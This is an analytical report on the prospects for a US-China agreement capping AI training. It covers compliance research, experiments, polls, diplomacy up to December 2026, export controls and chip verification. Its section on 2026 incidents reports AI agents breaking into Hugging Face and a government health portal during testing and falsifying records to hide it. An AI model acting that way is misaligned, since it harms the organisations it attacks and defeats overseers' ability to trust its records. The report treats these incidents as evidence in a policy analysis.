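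In 2019 Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas counted about 200 withdrawals from 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945. States were more likely to leave when they had lost bargaining power, when their preferences had diverged from those of other members, or when other members had left. The study did not find nationalism to be the main cause. An AI agreement between the United States and China would be especially vulnerable to one withdrawal leading to another, because if either country left, the other would have little reason to stay.

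The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer comparison with a cap on AI than currency rules are. In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that its members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after trying to account for the preferences that led states to join. That adjustment matters because sceptics have long suspected that the states that joined already didn't want nuclear weapons. The study is some of the best evidence that a security treaty can restrain its members. But it mostly concerns states that had no nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China would enter an AI agreement in a position more like that of the five recognised nuclear powers.

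### From many states to two rivals

Studies of this kind usually give every country the same weight. In the data on Article VIII, a year in St Lucia counts as much as a year in the United States. A cap on AI training would depend mostly on two governments, and an average over 133 countries is very weak evidence about either. Researchers can't solve this by studying more treaties, because few have limited rival great powers, and none has capped a technology used throughout the economy.

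Researchers can also count only the violations they can observe. Simmons could use the IMF's published record of each country's restrictions, but a government that hid a forbidden training run would be recorded as complying with the treaty.

Even an effect that looks large in these studies could be too small for AI. In the most cautious estimate that Simmons and Hopkins accept, a country one year past its last restrictions had a 24% chance of bringing them back if it had not signed, and 11% if it had. Suppose, for illustration, that two rivals each independently had those chances of breaking an AI cap every year. The chance that both would comply for five years would be about 6% without the commitment and 31% with it. That would be a clear success for currency rules, because a government that restricts payments one year can lift the restriction the next, but a model trained in violation of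 a cap would still exist after its owner returned to compliance.

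## Experiments, opinion surveys and interviews with negotiators

Experiments can avoid the selection effects that bias treaty studies, because researchers assign participants to conditions at random. But the participants are students or voters, who aren't deciding whether to give up a weapon or an industry.

### Games about a shared catastrophe

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues gave €40 each to students in groups of six. Over ten rounds the students could pay into a common fund. If the fund fell short of €120, everyone in the group risked losing whatever they had kept. If all six paid a fair share of €20, each was sure to keep the other €20. If nobody paid, each would keep an average of €4 when the risk of loss was 90%, €20 when it was 50%, and €36 when it was 10%. Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when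 it was 10%. Of these three risk levels, 10% is the closest to typical expert estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, although extinction would be far worse than losing €40.

Milinski's students knew exactly how much they had to raise, but in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when nobody knows the amount. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for efforts to avoid a catastrophe. A student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15, partly out of a separate €20 that no one could spend on chips. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual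 amounts, but they were free to ignore both.

In one version, the students knew that 150 chips would prevent the loss. Ten students could reach that total if each spent €6 on 15 chips. If nine did so, the tenth could save €6 by buying nothing, but would then lose €15. Each student therefore did best by buying 15 chips if the others did.

In another version, a computerised wheel picked the threshold from between 100 and 200 after the students had bought their chips, so only 200 chips were certain to be enough. Within that range, each additional expensive chip cost its buyer €1 and lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the buyer. Every chip also paid €0.05, but each student still did better by leaving the expensive chips to others, which turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

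| What the students knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought per group |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 succeeded, whether or not they knew the size of the loss. In each of the two failures, a single student had bought far fewer chips than promised. Of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, only four bought enough chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. Their chance was 20% at best, and all four failed.

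Agreeing on a target did not help. When only the threshold was uncertain, the average student proposed a target of 166 chips and pledged about 16, enough to give each group roughly 158, but the groups bought only 77 on average. Negotiators could similarly write a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP into a treaty, but a government that doubts that the danger begins there would still be tempted to leave the restraint to others.

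### How much uncertainty cooperation can survive

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the width of the range in which the threshold could lie. If the range is 20 chips wide, leaving out one chip raises the chance of losing €15 by five percentage points, an average loss of €0.75. Leaving it out also saves €0.95 (the €1 price minus the €0.05 payment), so the student gains. If the range is ten chips wide, leaving out one chip raises the chance by ten percentage points, an average loss of €1.50, so the student does better to buy it. The average loss equals the saving when the range is about 15.8 chips wide.

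| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145-to-155 version, the other six groups each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match the 2012 figures, so they appear to come from the same sessions and do not independently confirm the 2012 results.

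Nobody knows how much training compute would make a model dangerous. Experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of 100, and the amount changes as algorithms improve. In this respect, AI resembles the versions of the game in which every group failed.

But cooperation can survive a wider range if the loss is larger. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test a loss of €95 instead of €15, but by the same formula it would make buying chips worthwhile for each student even with a range of 100 to 200, provided the others bought them too. A government that thinks a catastrophe would be far worse than giving up some AI progress might therefore accept a ceiling without knowing exactly where the danger begins.

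The games also leave out much of what matters between states. A student who bought no chips saved a few euros but gained no power over the rest of the group. A state that trains in secret might gain such power, which makes the real problem harder. But governments can also negotiate for years, inspect each other and retaliate, while the students played anonymously and could not punish anyone. The experiments are good evidence that doubt about where danger begins can undermine cooperation, but they can't show how likely two rival governments are to overcome that doubt.

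### Whether voters punish leaders who break their word

Elected leaders may keep an agreement because breaking it would lose them support at home. Political scientists call this loss an audience cost. In an experiment published in 2007, the political scientist Michael Tomz described a fictional invasion to 1,127 American adults. Some read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that he had threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. Failing to carry out the threat raised disapproval of the president from 33% to 49%, although he sent no troops in either case.

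In an experiment published in 2014, Stephen Chaudoin varied whether people were told that a trade policy would break an international agreement. People without firm views on trade objected to the violation much more than people with firm views did. If this holds for AI, an agreement would do little to change the minds of voters who already strongly want the United States to race to develop it.

Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that Americans punished a president less for backing down if he said new information had changed his mind. A president who wanted to leave an AI agreement could cite secret intelligence that China was cheating, and voters would have no way to check it.

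Dustin Tingley and Tomz studied how citizens want to treat countries that fail to cooperate on climate change. In 2014, they reported little support for using less fossil fuel only if other countries did the same. People were much more supportive of imposing economic sanctions on polluters and criticising them publicly, especially if they were violating a treaty. A formal AI agreement might similarly make voters more willing to penalise a foreign violator. But people may be less willing to restrain their own country alone when they see the other side as a military rival.

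### American and Chinese opinion on AI

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. Of the American adults surveyed, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Roughly eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

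Rivalry with China looks more important in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults conducted from 16 to 18 September. Most respondents wanted AI development to slow down, and very few wanted it to stop, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. The United States could most easily slow down and stay ahead if China slowed down too, which is an argument for an agreement. But people who hold both views may still oppose letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

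Americans have expressed similar caution in earlier polls. In 2025, 77% of respondents wanted companies to get AI right even if that slowed progress, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% of 1,001 voters surveyed in July 2023 preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. That September, 63% of 1,118 Americans said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* The AI Policy Institute, which advocates a cautious approach, commissioned both 2023 polls. Because the polls worded their questions differently, these figures don't show whether concern has grown.

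In a 2024 poll, the same group came closer to asking about an international limit. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that 50% of 1,040 Americans wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23% preferred to build such systems as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. But the group asked about the United States enforcing rules on others, and did not ask whether Americans would accept rules that another country could enforce on them.

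Survey evidence from China is much weaker. In a 2023 survey of 17 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, 86% of respondents in China were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49% in the United States, according to Axios. This is little evidence of whether Chinese citizens would support an international cap, because people who trust their government to regulate AI may see less need for foreign supervision, and some may be reluctant to criticise the government.

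### Role-playing exercises and unofficial talks

Policy exercises let participants bargain as governments and companies instead of answering a single question. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described what facilitators had seen in 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. Players often reached international agreements, but these were often fragile, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These observations did not come from a controlled experiment, and the players knew their choices had no real consequences.

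American and Chinese experts also meet in unofficial talks. The Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, has long discussed AI and national security with Tsinghua University in Beijing. *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) attributes the survival of these talks to mutual interest rather than trust. The talks let experts test ideas before governments take a position, but the experts don't have to get a government to accept what they agree on.

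### What negotiators expect

In 2026 Jeremie and Edouard Harris published *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*, based on interviews. The brothers founded Gladstone AI, which wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government in 2024. They discussed their conclusions on Liron Shapira's podcast, where Shapira introduced the interviewees only as "the top arms control negotiators". How much weight the negotiators' opinion deserves depends on which agreements they worked on and whether they have dealt with China.

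Jeremie Harris told Shapira that a treaty was a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He also said that the technology to verify with confidence that China had stopped does not yet exist. Approval takes two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can always block a treaty. But the ratification objection applies only to formal treaties. Congress approved SALT I by ordinary majorities in both houses, and President Obama never submitted the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran to the Senate as a treaty. President Trump left that agreement in 2018, however, so a commitment that avoids the Senate may be easy for the next president to drop. The lack of verification would weaken an agreement in any legal form.

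The Harrises expect Trump and Xi to negotiate directly after a rogue AI causes a deadly disaster, such as a month-long power cut that kills two million people. They want the United States to prepare its means of enforcement before then. Jeremie Harris, known as a China hawk, had said in July that a treaty would "have to be on the table", according to NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*. He can think a treaty is necessary and still expect the two countries not to sign one.

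Seth Center led the State Department's delegation in AI talks with China in 2024. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he said the Chinese side had been courteous but had sought geopolitical advantage and had not taken the risks seriously. He saw some reasons for hope in 2026, because more Chinese researchers worry about the risks, China's leaders discuss them more openly, and the country is more confident now that it has several capable models. But he also thought Beijing might let the United States argue about slowing down while promoting Chinese models around the world. Center describes only one side of the talks, and Chinese officials might say much the same about the Americans.

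In the Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, also says concrete joint steps might need "some accident or crisis". Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, is less sure that a crisis would bring the two sides together. In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she suggests that a major security incident could make Beijing more cautious about releasing models for anyone to download. But China's behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic suggests it would close itself off and not share what had happened.

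That secrecy would matter for the kind of uncertainty Barrett and Dannenberg studied. If a model trained with 10^27 FLOP caused a disaster and models trained with 10^26 FLOP had not, governments would have some evidence that the danger began between those two levels. That tenfold range is still far wider than any in which the Magdeburg groups succeeded. If the country where the disaster began concealed its cause, governments would not have even that evidence.

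## What governments have agreed on AI up to December 2026

Governments have made many promises about AI since 2023, but none is known to cap training. Members of the European Union have given up the most freedom under these promises. The United States and China, which would both have to agree to a cap, have conceded almost nothing to each other.

| Step | Legal force | What governments gave up |
|---|---|---|
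| EU AI Act, 2024 | Binding on all 27 member states | The right to set and enforce their own rules for the largest models |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | Binding on states that ratify it | Some choice over how AI may affect human rights, outside defence and security |
| Summit declarations, 2023 to 2026 | None | Nothing |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue, 2025 | None | Nothing |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Two separate announcements | Nothing beyond a promise to talk and send alerts |
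| Shenzhen understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Oral | Possibly some freedom to automate major military operations |

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains the only compute threshold that a group of states is known to have jointly put into law. A developer whose model takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission then treats the model as a systemic risk unless the developer shows otherwise. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can change the threshold, but the European Parliament or the member states can block the change.

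These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

EU member states have given up real authority under the AI Act. The French government can't exempt the French developer Mistral or decide whether Mistral has complied. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties on general-purpose models with codes of conduct, but they later accepted the law. Member states probably gave up less than the United States would have, because most of the models above the Act's threshold came from companies outside the EU. They also already shared a common market and a Commission with long experience of regulating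 companies, while the United States and China share neither.

A company may train a model of any size above the threshold if it carries out the required safety work. If the Commission removes the model from the EU market, the company still has it and can sell it elsewhere. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and models used only for research and development before their release. A member state's armed forces could therefore build a model far above the threshold for their own use.

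### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. The parties promise that the use of AI will respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. A state that has signed but not ratified doesn't yet have to carry it out.

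The convention's exceptions exclude almost everything a training cap would cover. National defence is outside the convention, and governments don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. Training a new model would normally fall under that exception. Governments can either apply the convention's obligations to private companies or take other suitable measures. The parties report to a conference of member states, which can't impose fines.

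The convention illustrates Raustiala's point that a binding agreement can require little change. A government could ratify the convention and still approve every large training run on its territory.

### Summit declarations and UN bodies

In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England and declared that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the EU and 27 countries, not including China, promised to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the following summit.

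The Paris summit in February 2025 produced no such thresholds. About 60 countries, including China, signed a general statement about open and inclusive AI. The United States refused to sign, and its vice-president warned against excessive regulation. Britain also refused, because its government thought the statement did not adequately address global governance and national security. The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 was also voluntary.

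In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI governance. The panel can only do research and give advice, and its mandate excludes military AI. The United States still voted against appointing its members in February 2026, so it resists even this limited delegation. In September, the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre's *Statement* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The next day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

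### American and Chinese talks from Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese wanted to discuss American restrictions on their industry, according to Geopolitechs' analysis *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* Some Americans complained privately that China had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials, which fits Seth Center's account of the talks. A few months later, the United States hosted a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

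In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Official talks on AI then largely stopped until the spring of 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software and ways to exploit them. In April a US Treasury official said AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May. Geopolitechs suggests that Mythos was one of the main reasons.

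On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The White House announced the result on 25 September, and the Chinese government announced it a day later.

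*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical. The governments would hold a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel for incidents. The White House also claimed that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese announcement calls it AI. Neither announcement mentions compute, training or any limits.

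Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on when to notify each other. He thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) that breaks into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

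One side can easily cut such a channel during a dispute, when an AI incident would be most dangerous. The US and Chinese armed forces have held regular meetings since 1998 to prevent accidents at sea and in the air. According to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*, the meetings stopped in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and did not resume until April 2024.

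### The Shenzhen understanding

On 10 November Bessent said in a speech that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He also said the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging test methods would reveal some information, but each government would still decide alone what to do with the results.

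Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not conduct major military operations autonomously. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements and said it would not affect the competition for AI supremacy.

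No written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, but no limits on military systems. On the same day, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin put their declaration on nuclear war in writing, so the two could have done the same for military AI if both had wanted to.

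Neither the US nor the Chinese government has explained how their understanding on military AI would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It might require a commander to approve each strike, or it might let a commander approve a whole operation once and leave the rest to software. Under the looser reading, armed forces might not have to change anything.

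The understanding covers more kinds of operation than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, but the White House published the 2024 one in writing. The understanding also limits what states do with AI, which Vaynman and Volpe consider more realistic than limiting what states build. It does not restrict training, so a government could comply fully while training a model of any size.

The two leaders had not met again by early December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December and that they would meet there, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

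### What American officials say they oppose

American officials have given two reasons for rejecting limits. The first is that they oppose global regulation of AI on principle. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". If the administration holds to this position, it would reject an international limit even if China made a verified promise to stop.

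Bessent gave China as the reason on 8 September, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A government in a trust dilemma would reason this way, and it leaves room for a deal if China can show that it would hold back. The Center, a research and advocacy group that wants talks on slowing down, recognises that Bessent may instead have offered a convenient reason for a decision that Chinese cooperation would not change.

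The Trump administration prefers voluntary promises by companies. On 29 September, Trump and six American technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No law enforces the accord, and because no other state is a party to it, the United States made no concessions to other countries.

### Why China distrusts American proposals

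Bessent's claim that China would refuse to slow down is a rival's account of Chinese policy, and China's own public statements are less definite. According to the Chinese government's summary, cited in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Xi has also said that AI must always remain under human control. Neither statement is an offer to limit training, and a promise to prevent misuse would leave China free to build any model it liked.

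Before the September talks, Chinese state television published two conditions for discussing rules. The United States would have to distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and first show that any rules applied equally to its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks American companies already meet much of the second condition, because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028. Beijing could reasonably answer that investigations by individual states don't bind the federal government, which would be the other party to any agreement.

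According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese analysts doubt that the United States, which restricts China's access to chips, is proposing limits for the sake of mutual safety. Some think the United States seeks negotiations when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. They therefore have reason to read an American offer of talks as a sign that China is catching up, which makes waiting more attractive.

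Inspections are another obstacle. Outsiders who examined a model's training data and internal parameters could learn commercial and government secrets, so China would probably reject such access. Testing only the model's answers would be safer for China, but might not show whether China had kept its word. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem in arms control. Many Chinese observers also doubt that an American promise would survive a change of president or a hostile Congress, and the American record on trade and arms agreements supports their doubt.

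Beijing also has a diplomatic reason for caution. It presents itself as a representative of developing countries and wants the UN to lead on AI governance, and a private bargain with Washington would undermine that position. In 2026 China launched its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

### Support for an international body

On 21 September, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission launched a call for control of the most advanced AI models. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands. In the text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they urged companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring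 states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. More than 30 leaders had endorsed the call by the end of October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

The call does not bind its signatories, create an agency or set any threshold, as the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes. It also does not openly suggest slowing AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent from the launch, The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports.

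Most of the first signatories have no company that trains the largest models. An agency that supervised those companies would give these states some influence over a danger they can't control now, and would take little from them. Their support is therefore weak evidence of how the United States or China would respond. The Netherlands is an important exception because it is home to ASML, but its promise to explore an institution doesn't commit it to withhold ASML's chipmaking machines from anyone.

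Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. He told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four principles: human control of AI systems, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit. None of them would limit the size or speed of training.

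Burnham's government plans to seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order would keep British companies from facing stricter rules alone, but it also makes British law depend on governments that may never agree. The G20 decides by consensus, so the United States could block the compact. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, describes British talk of a "coalition of the willing" and expects little progress in Miami. A coalition could go ahead without the United States, but, like the WTO's substitute appeals system, it would not bind the United States.

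### The new US Congress

The November elections gave the Democrats at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favours slowing AI development. Some members of Congress want to go much further than the administration. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA.

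Passing such a law would be difficult. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so even if every Democrat supported it, it would need four Republicans. Wiblin thinks some AI bills could get them. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding the veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, including at least 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin doubts that a strong bill could get that many votes without another shocking incident.

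Congress could also attach AI rules to spending bills that the president can't easily reject, or make companies disclose under oath what they are training and with how much compute. Those disclosures would reduce secrecy inside the United States and could help a future inspector. But the Constitution leaves negotiation with other countries to the president, so Congress can't conclude an agreement with China by itself.

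A law that limited American AI training would also differ from an international commitment, because a later Congress could repeal it without consulting other countries. But it would meet China's demand that American rules apply to American companies first, and it would give Beijing better evidence of restraint than a speech would.

### How the 2026 incidents changed incentives

In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, during a safety exercise. They tried to hide the break-in by falsifying records, according to VOA. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked other organisations during testing. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal.

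These incidents had political effects. The leaders who signed the September call cited AI systems that had escaped their safeguards. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging the US government to support international efforts to slow automated AI development. Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face attack and the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, did the most to build support in Congress for action.

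Even before the July attack, the American government had become more willing to restrain its own companies. The Center for American Progress describes a secret licensing system that is officially voluntary, and reports that the administration used export controls to keep two Anthropic models off the market for weeks. Chinese models that anyone can download were exempt. The government opposes regulation in principle, but it restricted advanced AI when it was alarmed. This is evidence that it will accept restraint. It remained free to lift the restrictions at any time, however, so they don't show that it would commit itself to lasting limits.

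Restricting its own AI models can give the United States a reason to seek an agreement that holds China to matching rules. If the United States delays its models for safety checks and China does not, Chinese companies catch up. Geopolitechs cites estimates that the best Chinese models were about six to twelve months behind, which is close to the six-month gap in Gan's model. American controls would also achieve less if criminals or terrorists could get an equally dangerous model from China.

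But the incidents also strengthened the case for staying ahead. Bessent argued in November that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that hackers were already using. In race-model terms, an incident can raise both the perceived chance of catastrophe and the perceived value of winning, which push a government in opposite directions.

The most serious known incidents involved American companies, so the two governments may have drawn different lessons from them. The Center for American Progress thinks Chinese leaders probably see a rushed American model as a greater danger than their own models. If so, Beijing has a stronger reason to want American restraint, but not necessarily to accept limits itself.

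After the incidents, governments agreed mostly to exchange information. This has a precedent in the international reporting of nuclear accidents, which Geopolitechs credits to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Governments had to tell each other about accidents but could keep building reactors. The US-China channel is more like that arrangement than a cap on training.

The pressure continued through the end of the year. Burnham told Parliament that AI had helped attackers force services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline in November, although investigators had not established who was responsible. He also reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A government has a more immediate reason to act when it blames AI for attacks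 on its own services than when the risk seems distant.

### Chip export controls

The strongest international limit on China's training compute is US chip export controls, which China never accepted and whose strictness the United States alone decides. By November 2026, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese customers could buy under licence was the H200, which Bessent described as second-tier. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again to cover foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

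These controls reduce China's ability to train large models without requiring the United States to limit its own training. As long as American officials think the controls work, they have less reason to accept a cap on both countries. China sees the controls as evidence that American safety proposals are meant to hold it back.

China's commerce ministry has also warned of countermeasures. China's suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that American industry needs, was due to end in late November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the wider trade truce has a January deadline. A dispute over chips could therefore end the cooperation that the AI dialogue depends on.

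The controls could still help produce an agreement if the United States offered to relax them in return for verified limits. That offer may lose value as Chinese chips improve. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, although he thought the industry was probably many years behind.

Congress may also make the bargain harder. Wiblin expects majorities in both parties to support stricter export controls and thinks these would strengthen the American position in treaty talks. But they would do so only if the president could credibly offer to lift them. If Congress wrote the controls into law, China would have to limit its own training first and trust Congress to repeal them afterward.

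## Technical tests of whether limits on AI training can be checked

Jeremie Harris claims that no technology can yet confirm that China has stopped training. This is too pessimistic about some parts of verification, since inspectors could count chips at the few factories that make them, and satellites can already find the largest data centres. He is right about other parts. It is much harder to prove what the chips in a data centre are computing without exposing their owners' secrets, or to find a small site that a government is hiding.

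To check a cap on training, inspectors would have to count the chips that factories make, locate them, find out whether they are training a model or running one, and compare their findings with what the owner declared.

| Step | Method | Who would operate it | What a rival could learn | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count new chips | Inspectors at factories and a registry of chips | An international body | Production volumes, customers and perhaps manufacturing methods | Proposed |
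| Locate chips | Declarations, sales records, satellite images and site visits | National authorities, intelligence agencies and inspectors | The place and size of each large data centre | Satellite tracking in use, site visits in use under other treaties |
| Establish what the chips are doing | Inspectors on site, power and network measurements, records kept by the chips | Inspectors and data-centre operators | Patterns of use and possibly customers' secrets | Software classifiers tested with cooperative operators, secure chip records only proposed |
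| Compare with the declaration | Fingerprints of network traffic and reruns of sampled work | A secure facility that both sides trust | Little more than the fingerprints, if the design works | Simulated in software |

### Counting chips at the factory

TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI hardware, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper contains a full draft agreement and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Most AI chips are made with versions of a single process that probably only two or three plants can run.

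TSMC also dominates packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and no other company can do this at a comparable scale (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). Other bottlenecks are ASML's printing machines and the fast memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make.

Under the draft agreement, inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to the data centre where its owner installs it. They can recognise an AI chip by its design, even when they can't judge its capabilities from the outside. An AI chip has far more fast memory than a phone chip and has circuits specialised for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI.

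The most important factories are in Taiwan, which China doesn't recognise as a state, so Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest using Taiwan's nuclear inspections as a model. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear plants under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

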